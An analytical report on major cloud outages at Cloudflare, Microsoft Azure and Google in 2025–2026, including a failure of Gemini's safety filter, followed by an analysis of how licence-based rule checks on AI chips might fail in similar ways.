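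Many customers could restore their prefixes through the dashboard, but for about 300 prefixes the program had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to rebuild those settings. Tuber and Trumic give the duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, although their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, is an hour shorter. The plan included a snapshot system that would have let engineers return quickly to an earlier state, but it was not yet in use.

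The programmers had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, but not what the program would do by itself. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) describes cleanup as inherently dangerous, because engineers can be fairly sure that nobody uses an old piece of data and still be wrong. After Google's outage in June, Hochstein had repeated a conjecture that once a system is very reliable, most of its major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or a component meant to improve reliability. The February outage and the December off switch both fit this conjecture, but it is loose enough that Hochstein could not tell whether Google's quota system counted as such a component.

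Cloudflare completed the programme in April 2026, having aimed for the end of March, and announced this on 1 May in *Code Orange* (2026). The most important new tool, Snapstone, packages a configuration change and releases it in stages while monitoring the network's health. Teams can use it for a data file like the one that failed in November, or for a single setting like the one that failed in December. Cloudflare wrote that "in most cases" its internal changes no longer reach the whole network instantly, which implies that some still do.

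Cloudflare also decided when its own systems should fail open. They first try the last known good configuration, which it calls "fail stale". If none is available, each product fails open or closed, as its team has decided in advance. A faulty bot file would now leave the old file in use, and if there were no old file, visitors would pass without a score. This order is sensible because the choice between open and closed arises only when there is no older configuration. It still depends on the program detecting that the new configuration is bad, and a file of normal length with the wrong features would be accepted.

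Cloudflare's engineers built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 important services in emergencies, and more than 200 people practised using them on 7 April. These backups shorten outages, but each is also another entry point that Cloudflare has to protect from intruders.

The company also wrote a set of mandatory programming rules, which AI reviewers apply to all new code. One of them forbids the instruction that made the new proxy stop in November. Cloudflare believes that the rules would have blocked the code behind both 2025 outages. They probably would have, but the company wrote them with those outages in mind, so the outages are a poor test of how well the system finds unfamiliar mistakes.

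There is little public evidence yet on whether the programme has worked. outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues in EU region* (2026) records dashboard and API failures in one region on 20 November 2026, while cached files and security features at Cloudflare's sites kept working. The programme aimed to limit failures in this way, but the notice gives no cause, so the new safeguards may not have limited this one.

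### 8 December 2025: two Azure clouds lose the same key

Customers use Azure Resource Manager to create and change resources in Microsoft's cloud. It checks each operation against authorization policies stored in Cosmos DB, a database that copies them to every region. On 8 December, it lost access to those policies in two separate clouds, one for China and one for the US government. The policies were intact, but Resource Manager could no longer open the database because an automatic system had replaced the key.

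According to Microsoft, Resource Manager's engineers meant to replace this key by hand, moving traffic to a second key before regenerating the old one. But when they registered the databases with Microsoft's key management system, someone left automatic replacement on. The mistake had no effect until the timers ran out about ten months later, much as a grace period delayed the effect of Google's error in 2020.

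Microsoft had created the keys for both clouds on the same day in February 2025. The clouds share no databases or keys, but their timers started within hours of each other, so their failures were also close together.

| Stage | China cloud | Government cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Outage began (UTC) | 08:50 | 16:04 |
| From the start until engineers began to apply a fix | 2 hours 26 minutes | 34 minutes |
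| From then until they began restarting Resource Manager | 2 hours 44 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| From the restarts to full recovery | 4 hours | 15 minutes |
| Total | 9 hours 10 minutes | 3 hours 9 minutes |

The Government outage was six hours shorter than the one in China. Engineers already knew the likely cause, which saved almost two hours at the start, but most of the difference came after the restarts began. Microsoft did not explain why this last stage took so much longer in China. Many services there had recovered about two hours before the outage ended, so a few slow ones account for part of its length.

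Microsoft reported in its review that the keys in the two clouds were replaced about three hours apart, yet customers lost service more than seven hours apart. Open connections or saved policies may have kept the Government cloud running for a while after its key changed, but Microsoft does not say so. The timing of that change affects how long engineers had to prevent the second outage after they identified the cause in China at 10:37 UTC. If the Government key changed three hours after the outage in China began, they had a little over an hour to find and stop the second timer. If it changed when Government customers lost service, they had more than five hours. Microsoft acknowledged that its engineers had discussed the risk to other clouds but had not understood the fault well enough to act.

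If Microsoft had deliberately set the keys to expire a week apart, engineers could have caught the problem in the first cloud before it reached the second.

Failing open would have been a poor remedy because Resource Manager, which can delete databases and grant access, would have approved every request while it could not read its policies. Using a saved copy of the last valid policies would have been safer. A copy that expired after 12 hours would have covered both outages, though someone whose access was revoked that day might have briefly kept it.

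Microsoft's list of repairs does not include such a copy. The company checked all its clouds for keys with the same mistake and paused automatic replacement of managed keys. It also planned to make Cosmos DB block regeneration of a key still in use, with a public preview due by April 2026 and general release by August. A similar check on sign-in keys would probably have prevented Microsoft's outage of March 2021.

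### 22 December 2025: a change that failed on Monday morning

Companies use Entra Privileged Identity Management to give administrators powerful roles only when they need them. An administrator activates a role for a limited time, sometimes with a colleague's approval. On 22 December, many activations failed or were very slow for almost ten and a half hours.

Microsoft had been changing how the service manages its databases. It released the new configuration in stages from 15 December, and each stage looked healthy. With the change, every request needed slightly more computing resources. If, for example, the processor time for each request rose by 50%, a group of servers at 40% of its capacity would rise to 60% and keep working normally, but a group at 70% would need 105%.

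The change reached a heavily used group of servers at 22:08 UTC on Friday 19 December. Customers began to see errors at 08:05 on Monday, 58 hours later. The weekend probably explains the delay, since few administrators activate roles on a Saturday, though Microsoft does not mention this. Microsoft's waiting period at each stage can miss the busiest hours if it falls on a weekend.

The service's overload defence counted requests, and it never started because the number of requests was normal. The slower requests held their database connections for longer, until no connections were free.

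Engineers received the first alert after 21 minutes. They restarted databases and added servers, which helped only partly. At 16:37 they also began to reverse the configuration change, although they had not yet linked it to the errors. The change had been in place since Friday, so it was a less obvious cause. The service recovered by 18:30.

During the outage, roles that administrators had already activated still expired on time, but people could not reliably activate new ones or give up a role early. Access therefore kept shrinking, which is safer for security but could leave a company with too few administrators to handle another incident.

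Microsoft planned to make the service add servers when processors are busy, to monitor the number of free database connections, and to help engineers link late failures to earlier changes. Measuring the processor time for each request might have caught the fault in the first stage. Error rates stayed normal there because the servers had spare capacity, but processor time per request would already have risen by the same proportion as on the busy servers.

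## 2026: a policy job at Azure, Gemini's safety filter and saved configurations

Six weeks after the role-activation outage in Entra, another of Microsoft's automatic systems caused a longer outage. On 2 February 2026, a job that enforces a security rule cut off access to files that Azure needs to set up virtual machines. On 27 February, a configuration change took down the safety filter that checks requests to Google's Gemini models. On 30 September, many of Azure's network gateways restarted within a short time and overloaded the system that supplies their settings. One type of gateway recovered by using saved copies of its settings, more than an hour before Microsoft's engineers found the cause.

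### 2 February: a security rule hits the wrong accounts

Azure keeps files in storage accounts. An account can allow anonymous access, which lets anyone read its files without signing in. Leaving this on by mistake may expose private files, so Microsoft regularly runs a job that turns off anonymous access in the accounts Microsoft manages, except those that need it.

The exceptions include accounts that hold virtual machine extensions, small programs that configure, secure and monitor a machine. New machines download these extensions anonymously early in setup. According to Microsoft's final review, a data synchronisation problem made the job treat some of these accounts as ordinary and switch off their anonymous access. Customers in many regions then had trouble creating virtual machines or adding machines to Kubernetes clusters.

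GitHub, Microsoft's service for hosting software projects, runs customers' tests and builds on virtual machines called hosted runners. GitHub (2026) reported that these were unavailable from 18:35 to 22:15 UTC and that the larger ones did not fully recover until 00:30. GitHub normally moves this work automatically when a region has trouble, but this fault affected all regions. Customers who ran the jobs on their own machines with other providers were not affected.

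In its monthly availability report, GitHub traced the mistake to a loss of telemetry, the status and usage data that systems send to a central collector. Microsoft did not mention this loss in its review, but the loss could explain the synchronisation problem. If the job used records of recent anonymous reads to decide which accounts needed the access, missing records would have made busy accounts look unused. Google's quota system failed in a similar way in December 2020, when it acted on a false report of zero usage.

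### How the job got past a regional rollout

Microsoft had set up the job to run in one region at a time, with a health assessment that should have stopped it when something broke. A defect in that assessment let the wrong list of accounts spread quickly to many regions.

Microsoft's preliminary review had blamed the synchronisation problem for the spread as well as for the selection of the wrong accounts. It also put the start of the outage at 19:46, an hour and 43 minutes later than the final review did. The final review attributed the spread to a separate fault that left the damage undetected. If Microsoft had fixed only the synchronisation problem, another bad list could still have spread in the same way.

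Microsoft did not say what the health assessment measured. It may have checked only the storage accounts, which were working normally and blocking anonymous reads as the rule required, while the failures appeared in a different product. To catch such a fault, the job would have to create a test virtual machine in the first region and confirm that it starts properly before moving on.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
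|---|---|
| 18:03 | Customers began to see failures |
| 18:29 | Monitoring detected a growing number of failures in some regions |
| 19:46 | Microsoft connected the failures in different regions |
| 19:55 | Failure rates passed the alert thresholds |
| 21:15 | Engineers confirmed on a test instance that restoring access worked |
| 21:18 | They identified the job and stopped it |
| 21:50 | They began to restore access region by region |
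| 00:08 | The managed identity service became overloaded in East US, then in West US |
| 00:30 | Engineers had restored access to all the storage accounts |
| 00:50 and 02:00 | They finished adding servers to the identity service, but it stayed overloaded |
| 03:55 | They began to remove all traffic from it |
| 04:25 | They gradually let traffic back in |
| 06:05 | The identity service had cleared its backlog |

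The job ran for three and a quarter hours before anyone stopped it. For 77 minutes of that time, starting with the first signs of trouble at 18:29, Microsoft had not yet recognized that the problems in different regions were connected. Separate thresholds for each region can miss a fault that causes only a small increase in failures in each one. If failures rise from 1% to 3% in 20 regions and the alarm in each is set at 5%, no alarm goes off, although 20 simultaneous increases are very unlikely to be a coincidence. An alarm based on the number of regions getting worse would catch such a fault much sooner.

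### Restored access overloads the identity service

A managed identity lets a program on Azure sign in to other services without a stored password. The service that issues these identities stayed up during Microsoft's sign-in outage of September 2020, but the repair of the storage accounts brought it down in February 2026.

Work that depended on the extensions had been waiting for hours while machines could not get them. At 00:07, engineers finished restoring several heavily used East US extensions that rely on managed identities. The waiting work resumed all at once, and within a minute the identity service was receiving more requests than it could process. Programs retried their failed requests, which added to the load.

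Azure's routing system then sent many of the retries to West US, which became overloaded too. Moving traffic works well if a region has lost its servers and its neighbour has spare capacity, but not if the problem is too much traffic. Suppose each region can process 100 requests a second and normally receives 60. If East US receives 300 and passes the 200 it can't process to West US, West US receives 260, and both are overloaded.

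Engineers noticed the overload within minutes and added servers, then added a larger group. The failure was metastable, however, and retries kept arriving too fast for the service to recover. At 03:55, the engineers began cutting off all traffic to repair the servers without load. Half an hour later, they began gradually restoring traffic, and the service recovered by 06:05.

Cutting off the traffic and bringing it back took two hours and ten minutes. If the engineers had started at 00:50, when the first group of new servers failed to help, the same steps would have restored service at about 03:00, three hours earlier. That was less clear at the time, since refusing every request in two large regions is drastic and more servers would have been enough for a smaller surge.

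Most other regions processed their waiting requests without trouble, so restoring access one region at a time limited the damage. In East US, Microsoft could also have released the waiting requests in batches and let the identity service catch up after each one.

The final review lists seven repairs with estimated completion dates.

| Repair | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limit sudden surges and retries to the managed identity service | February |
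| Fix the data synchronisation problem and the gaps in detecting it | March |
| Practise reversing the job, and automate this where possible | April |
| Keep more spare capacity for recoveries | April |
| Connect the job's rollout to measures of service health | May |
| Improve how programs retry | June |
| Stop failures in one region from spreading to its partner | July |

The preliminary list did not include the May repair, which addresses the spread across regions. Microsoft also moved the synchronisation fix from February to March. Until that fix was in place, the job was safe only if Microsoft kept it off or checked its targets another way. Microsoft does not say in the review which it chose.

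### 27 February: Gemini's safety filter

Google sells access to its Gemini models through Vertex AI, its cloud service for running AI. These models all rely on a shared safety-filtering service. Like Service Control, this policy service must handle a request before the customer gets an answer, but it checks content, such as whether a prompt asks for help with something dangerous.

On 27 February, a configuration change enabled a faulty path in the code of Gemini's safety filter. Certain requests triggered the fault and the filter lost capacity, according to the final report in Google Cloud's incident feed. Customers saw more errors for every Gemini model, both in US regions and through the global endpoint (an address that can send requests to any region). Automatic alerts reached engineers after 17 minutes. The engineers restored the previous configuration and added capacity, which ended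 the outage after 1 hour and 58 minutes.

The filter seems to have failed closed, since customers received errors instead of unfiltered answers. Google did not say what share of requests failed, or whether any answers got through without a check. The errors depended on how customers paid:

| Customers | Main error | When most errors stopped (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| Those who had reserved capacity | 503 (service unavailable) | 06:00 |
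| Those who paid for each use | 429 (resource exhausted) | 06:20 |

Reserving capacity shortened the outage by about 20 minutes but did not prevent it, because all customers depended on the same filter. The 429 code was also misleading because it normally means that a customer has used up a quota. Some customers may therefore have looked for a fault in their own programs or asked for a higher limit during the outage.

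Several other Google products that use Gemini also had problems, including the AI agent in Google Cloud's customer support. Customers who asked that agent about the errors could have run into the same failure, much as GitLab's engineers had with Google's support system in December 2020.

As in June 2025, a fault in a shared checker stayed harmless until particular data reached it. The trigger in 2025 was a new policy record, which ordinary traffic could not supply, but in February 2026 it was customers' own requests, so a canary had a fair chance of catching the fault. If one request in 10,000 triggers the fault, a canary that handles 100,000 requests will receive about ten of them. If one in a million does, the canary has about a 10% chance of receiving any.

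Google's report does not describe how the company released the configuration. Google promises "mandatory validation checkpoints", which suggests that engineers could previously release such a change without passing one. It also promises closer monitoring of critical dependencies. It gives no date for either.

Letting requests through unfiltered whenever the filter fails would be a poor general policy. A company that summarises invoices would probably accept two hours without a filter, but people looking for dangerous instructions would also benefit. Google could instead keep part of the filter running on the previous configuration while it releases a new one, and switch requests back if the new one fails. This would require extra servers during each rollout, but Google would not have to choose between returning errors and returning unfiltered answers. Switching back would not help if a dangerous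 new kind of request had made the previous configuration unsafe.

### 30 September: paused updates resume together

Azure's network gateways connect customers' private networks to the cloud. Although gateways are not policy services, one that can't get its current settings must either wait for them or use old ones, just like a server that can't reach its policy records.

Microsoft had paused operating system updates for a group of gateways. When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short period, and the restarting gateways all requested their configuration from their region's shared control plane. An earlier change had made each of these requests slower to process. The surge of slower requests overloaded the control planes in at least 33 regions, and customers had trouble managing their gateways for five hours and 45 minutes.

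Some customers of ExpressRoute, Azure's private link to a company's own offices or data centres, lost their connection altogether. Each ExpressRoute gateway has redundant instances so that one can carry traffic while another restarts. The update system should restart one instance and wait until it is ready before restarting its partner. According to Microsoft, instances reported a healthy status before they had recovered their configuration and routes. The system therefore restarted the partner too early, and neither could forward traffic.

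After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways loaded the last known good configurations they had saved locally. The affected ExpressRoute gateways were connected again by 22:36 UTC. Microsoft's engineers identified the slower processing as a main cause at 23:55 and finished reversing that change at 02:15.

A gateway that failed at 20:43, when monitoring first detected lost connections, was down for roughly half an hour. It might have stayed offline for up to five and a half hours without the saved copies. The fallback did not require a diagnosis, unlike most of the remedies in earlier outages. It came close to static stability, but the gateways still stopped working before it took effect.

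### What a shorter wait would risk

Microsoft did not explain why the gateways wait 30 minutes. A one-minute wait would have prevented almost all of the lost connection time in September, but gateways would also use old settings much more often when nothing serious was wrong.

Suppose 10,000 gateways restart in a month, and fetching the configuration takes more than one minute for 2% of them and more than 30 minutes for 0.01%. If gateways waited one minute before using a saved copy, 200 would start from saved copies, compared with only one if they waited 30 minutes. If one saved copy in 50 is out of date, the shorter wait would put about four gateways a month on outdated settings. Often this would do little harm, but an old configuration might reconnect a former partner's network that a company had just disconnected.

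A short wait can also hide a fault, because gateways would appear healthy while new settings failed to reach them, and customers might not realise that their changes had no effect. A gateway that uses a saved copy should therefore alert engineers and keep trying to fetch the current one, with random delays between attempts so that it doesn't add to an overload.

The best wait also depends on what the other instance is doing. A gateway could wait 30 minutes if the other instance is still carrying traffic, since the customer would be barely affected, but only one or two minutes if neither instance has a configuration, since the customer would have no connection during the wait. The gateways' health reports were wrong in September, however, so this rule would need a direct test of whether the other instance was forwarding traffic.

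Microsoft expected to make paused updates resume in stages by October 2026. It gave itself until March 2027 to improve the gateways' health checks. Its review does not mention shortening the 30-minute wait.

### A health check that restarted working servers

The gateways' health check was too lenient. A day earlier, an overly strict health check had prolonged an outage in the Sweden Central region of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models.

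For each request, Azure OpenAI looks up the customer's account settings in a shared regional service, much as other cloud services consult a policy service. On 29 September, Microsoft updated a program that used this service, and the update emptied the program's cache during the busiest hours. Two defects then made most lookups bypass the cache. Traffic to the shared service rose to about 20 times its normal level, and its servers ran out of network connections.

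Each server's health check tested whether the server could open a connection to the database. The database was healthy, but the overloaded servers could not reach it, so they failed the check and Azure restarted them. That left fewer servers to handle the load, so more of them failed. Engineers tried adding servers, memory and processing power. At 15:40 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the outage began, they removed the database test from the health check. The restarts stopped, and service recovered 18 minutes later.

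A health check for a policy service has to distinguish a broken server from one that can't reach something else. Restarting may fix a broken server, but it can't restore a missing connection and may erase saved policies that the server could still have used.

Microsoft had a similar overload in the same region in January, when slow cache responses caused too many requests to reach the service that stores Azure OpenAI's metadata. It planned to limit these requests by February. The trigger in September was different, but an overloaded cache again passed too much work to the systems behind it.

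### Saved copies of bad data

Saved configurations help most when current ones are missing. In March 2026, an Azure OpenAI outage involved data that arrived but was incomplete.

The outage began on 9 March when Microsoft enabled settings for the GPT-5.2 model that the software running it did not yet support. The early stages of the rollout had too few copies of the model to reveal the problem, so the change reached the whole fleet. Monitoring also detected the failures slowly because they produced 400 errors, which normally mean the customer has made a mistake.

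While engineers were reversing the change, an unrelated fault left the traffic-routing system with incomplete information about which regions had capacity, so it sent too many requests to a few regions. Customers there received more errors even though other regions were available. The whole outage lasted 20 hours and 12 minutes.

Microsoft has since added a saved, known-good copy of the routing information for use when the capacity service cannot supply the latest data. This will help if the service stops responding, but it would have helped in March only if the routing system had detected that the data was incomplete. It might be enough for the system to switch to the saved copy if half the regions disappear from the list within a minute, and to keep using it until someone confirms that those regions are gone. A large real failure could look the same, so the system would also need to stop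 sending traffic to any region that did not respond.

Engineers who restore an older configuration by hand also have to restore all of it. On 8 October 2026, Google changed how it distributed uploads among storage servers in its us-central1 region, which overloaded some servers for twelve and a half hours. Uploads failed again the next day for nearly six hours because engineers had only partly rolled back a related feature.

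### Which promises from 2025 show up in 2026

Google's incident feed lists eight incidents from February to October 2026, and none is a failure of Service Control. That is mildly encouraging, but the feed is incomplete. It omits a long Gemini outage on 10 June, for which CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) quotes Google's report. CRN's list omits both February outages described above, so press coverage is an unreliable guide to failures in policy systems.

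The incidents in 2026 give a mixed picture of whether the companies applied the lessons of 2025 more widely.

| Promise made in 2025 | Related incident in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google: enable new code gradually in critical programs | A configuration change enabled faulty code in Gemini's shared filter |
| Google: use random, growing delays to prevent restart surges | A surge of restarting programs prolonged an outage on 1 September |
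| Google: inform customers faster | Google first reported the Gemini filter outage after it had ended |
| Microsoft: monitor free database connections in its role-activation service | Azure OpenAI's lookup service ran out of network connections, and its measurements did not show this clearly |
| Microsoft: help engineers link late failures to earlier changes | Engineers needed almost three and a half hours to find the change that had slowed the gateways' control plane |

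The Gemini outage is the clearest sign that a lesson from the Service Control outage did not spread. After that earlier outage, Google had promised to use feature flags. A configuration change that enables code does the same job as a flag, but it gives little protection if it takes effect widely before anyone sees the errors. The Gemini outage is weaker evidence about Google's promise to make checks fail open, because there are better reasons for a safety filter to fail closed than for a quota check to do so.

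The surge on 1 September followed a human error. Google had planned to upgrade a data centre's routers one at a time, but a technician received the full list of transceivers (the parts that link fibre-optic cables to a router) to replace, without instructions about the order. The technician unplugged all the cables within 13 minutes. When the connections returned, many programs on Cloud Run and App Engine, two services that host applications, started at once and overwhelmed the systems that supply their files. Some customers had problems until 11:52 Pacific time, three hours after technicians had restored most of the cables. Random delays might have shortened these problems, but Google does not say whether the services already used them.

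Microsoft mostly repairs only the service that failed. It planned stronger overload protection for managed identities by February 2026, for the Azure OpenAI lookup service by October 2026 and for the gateways' control plane by June 2027, each time after an outage. In December 2025, a small increase in the work each request needed exhausted the role-activation service at its next busy period, and slower gateway requests did much the same nine months later. Reviewing every shared control plane after December might have revealed the gateways' weakness, but it would have taken far more work than repairing one service.

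Google's public notices remained slow. Google Cloud posted its first notice about the Gemini filter at 08:12 Pacific time, three hours and 35 minutes after the errors began and more than an hour and a half after they stopped. In the October storage outage, engineers detected the problem after 50 minutes, but Google did not create a public record until almost seven and a half hours after the outage began.

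## 2023 to 2026: what the record implies for rule checks on AI chips

Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare ended most of their outages by changing software on their own servers. Some researchers and US lawmakers want checks on AI chips that belong to other people. A chip might have to confirm its location, or it might run some or all workloads only while it holds a valid signed rule or licence. The second kind of chip would depend on whoever signs its rules or licences, much as a cloud product depends on its policy service.

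The idea of rule checks on AI chips grew out of export controls. In 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricts sales of advanced chips abroad, was looking for technical mechanisms to support its rules. Two research organisations published reports in January 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) proposed starting with updates to exported chips' firmware (the low-level software stored on a device) that would tie each chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence. RAND examined a similar scheme called offline licensing.

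### Licences that run out

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned offline licensing into a detailed design. A licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip uses it as follows:

1. At startup, or when its allowance runs out, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence.
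2. It checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the licence names this chip, has a higher serial number than any earlier one and grants a sensible allowance.
3. If the licence is valid, the chip records it as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
4. If the chip has no valid licence, it reports an error and refuses all work until it receives one.

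Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about 5.8 days at two billion cycles a second. A chip can store several licences, so it does not need a connection to the regulator while it runs. An owner who keeps chips off the internet could apply for licences by email and load them by hand.

A power cut disrupts this design more than a lost connection does. A chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers down, because an owner could tamper with an ordinary record of the remainder and reuse the allowance. After even a brief power cut, every chip in a data centre would need a new licence at the same time, and any chip without a spare licence would have to wait for one.

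The chip also needs a tamper-resistant record of the licences it has used. Petrie suggests fuses that the chip can burn only once, and estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If it had 100 and each licence used one, weekly licences would exhaust them in less than two years, even without power cuts. This would give a regulator a reason to grant longer licences, but a smuggled chip would then take longer to stop working. A chip without secure memory would need fresh approval every time it started, which would make it almost as dependent on a working server as a cloud product.

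*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes a milder option, in which a chip keeps working at reduced capacity after its licence runs out.

### A rule checker beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more ambitious design, known as flexHEG. A small computer called a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read the data and instructions that pass through. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can burn fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. This tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

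The guarantee processor can issue signed statements about the chip's work, for example that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing how the company trained it. It can also, optionally, enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities during training.

Rules would change over time, so the guarantee processor has to accept updates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a process in which *n* parties hold signing keys and an update needs valid signatures from at least *k* of them. A new version of the whole system might need a large majority, while a change to one number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures.

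An owner who disliked a new rule could choose not to install it. To prevent this, each licence could state the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a device that blocks its chip unless it receives an update every three months. They think a licence that expires is the only reliable way to stop a chip remotely, because the owner controls which messages reach the device and could block an order to stop.

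*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the design to agreements between states. In its basic scheme, every state in a group of "approvers" signs each update, which expires after a period such as three months. A device locks when its rules expire. If the states can't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the current ones. The first versions might last only a month, so engineers could quickly replace any that contained bugs.

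### What exists in December 2026

Chips that enforce rules this way remain a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classified 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and noted that those in policy proposals remained largely unexamined from an engineering standpoint.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has developed a more limited tool. The company says customers can install the software to monitor the health and inventory of their chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*). An optional feature can indicate which country a chip is in, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

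The feature relies on network delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a trusted server within ten milliseconds, it can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow answer is much less informative because either distance or network congestion could cause the delay.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger without legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The quoted text clearly allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require one. Under the same text, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory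 until about four years after enactment, if at all.

Nothing in those passages would make a chip stop, so in effect it would fail open. If a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, someone would have to report this to the government, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. If the location servers went down, officials might receive thousands of false reports, but customers would lose no computing. The record of cloud outages is therefore a much weaker argument against this bill than against licences that expire.

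The bill was close to passing in early December 2026, but on 4 December it was not yet law. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval lawmakers needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

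The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Foster is right, enforcing rules about what a chip computes is much harder than confirming its location.

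### Cloud services and governed chips compared

Petrie and colleagues do not compare their design with cloud outages. Nvidia comes closer in its public objection to built-in controls, where it warns of single points of failure, but its main example is an encryption chip from the 1990s. There is no large fleet of governed chips to study, so any comparison has to start from the published designs.

| Question | Cloud policy service | Chip with a licence | Chip with enforced rules |
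|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The provider's staff and programs, and customers' administrators | A regulator, or several together | A group of approvers, possibly states |
| How does a change spread? | Database copying, often within seconds | Each chip receives a new licence by any channel | Owners install a signed update before a deadline |
| What does it check, and when? | Almost every request, as it arrives | The licence, at startup and when the allowance runs out | Workloads as they run, and the age of the rules |
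| What happens without an answer? | Depends on the check; some requests can use a saved result | The chip works until its licences run out, then refuses everything | The chip works until its rules expire, then locks or runs only basic workloads |
| Who can repair it? | The provider's engineers | The manufacturer, with signed firmware | The approvers, with a signed update |

The main advantage of governed chips is that they can keep working for days or months without outside contact. A chip may check its work constantly, but it checks against a local copy of the rules, just as AWS's regions use local copies of permission records. Cloud engineers need to revoke access quickly, but a regulator who wants to stop a smuggled chip can probably wait a week.

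Faulty rules are a weakness in both. An update with enough valid signatures may still contain a mistake that every approver missed.

Changes to single numbers need particular care. Approvers could test new rules for weeks and still repeat Google's mistake with Service Control by sending a new compute limit to every chip at once. The agreed range that Petrie and Aarne suggest would help if the device checks each new value against it before using the value, and treats a blank as outside the range.

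Location rules would reintroduce much of the cloud's dependence on live responses from a server. Petrie and colleagues consider a rule that restricts a chip if it can't confirm its position with a trusted server. A failed network link would then trigger the same restriction as a move to a forbidden country. They suggest letting chips use servers run by several states, which would also help during an ordinary outage.

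### One million chips on seven-day licences

If a regulator licenses 1,000,000 chips for seven days at a time and its licence server goes down for three hours, the number of chips that stop depends almost entirely on when they renew their licences.

| Renewal pattern | Chips that stop |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the week, each chip renewing at the moment of expiry | About 17,900 (1.8%) |
| Spread evenly, each chip renewing a day early | None |
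| Every licence expires during the outage, and no chip has renewed early | 1,000,000 |

The 1.8% is three hours divided by the 168 hours in a week. More generally, if licences last *L* hours, chips renew *m* hours early and the server is down for *D* hours, the share of chips that stop is:

(*D* − *m*) / *L*, or zero if *D* is no longer than *m*

Microsoft's sign-in outage of March 2021 lasted almost 14 and a half hours and would have stopped no chips if they had a one-day margin. A 48-hour outage would stop about 14% of them. But the margin also lets a chip run for up to eight days, instead of seven, after the regulator decides to stop renewing its licence.

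Losing even 1.8% of chips could be disruptive, because large training runs synchronize thousands of chips, and one stopped chip can hold up the rest. If chips renew at expiry and their expiry times are random, a job on 100 chips has an 84% chance of losing at least one during the three-hour outage. A job on 10,000 chips would lose about 180. The regulator could instead give all the chips in a job the same expiry time and stagger the expiry times of different jobs. About 1.8% of jobs would then stop, whatever their size.

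Ordinary events could cause the worst case, in which every licence expires together. A company might switch on a new data centre in one day, or all its chips might restart after a power cut. Two of Microsoft's clouds lost access to their policies on the same day in December 2025 because their keys were the same age. Rules that expire on a calendar date would be even riskier, since every device in the world would have the same deadline. An outage of a few hours would matter only to owners who had left the update until the last moment, but a failure to agree on new rules would affect everyone.

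If all 1,000,000 chips request licences when the server returns, and it can issue 500 a second, the last chip waits 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. That capacity is a generous assumption, since it is about 300 times the load in a normal week, which is about 1.7 requests a second. A server that could handle only ten times the normal load would need almost 17 hours.

Retries could make the wait longer, as they did in many cloud outages. But a late licence is still useful, unlike a late reply from a cloud service. The server could issue licences in order and save each one until the chip collected it, so repeated requests would not have to create new work. Chips could also spread their requests at random over 40 minutes, which would reduce the load to about 417 requests a second, but with a reliable queue this would only make the average chip wait slightly longer.

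### A rule that crashes the checker

When a licence server fails, chips keep working until their licences run out, but a rule that crashes the checker stops every chip that loads it, no matter how much time is left on the chip's licence. Renewing licences early would only make this second failure happen sooner.

Slow distribution would give some protection. If chips load a new rule when they renew their weekly licences, about 6,000 of the 1,000,000 load it each hour. A regulator who noticed the crashes after an hour could withdraw the rule with 0.6% of chips affected. This protection disappears if owners' software installs every update as soon as it comes out. A planned staged rollout would be better, for example sending the rule to 10,000 chips and waiting a week.

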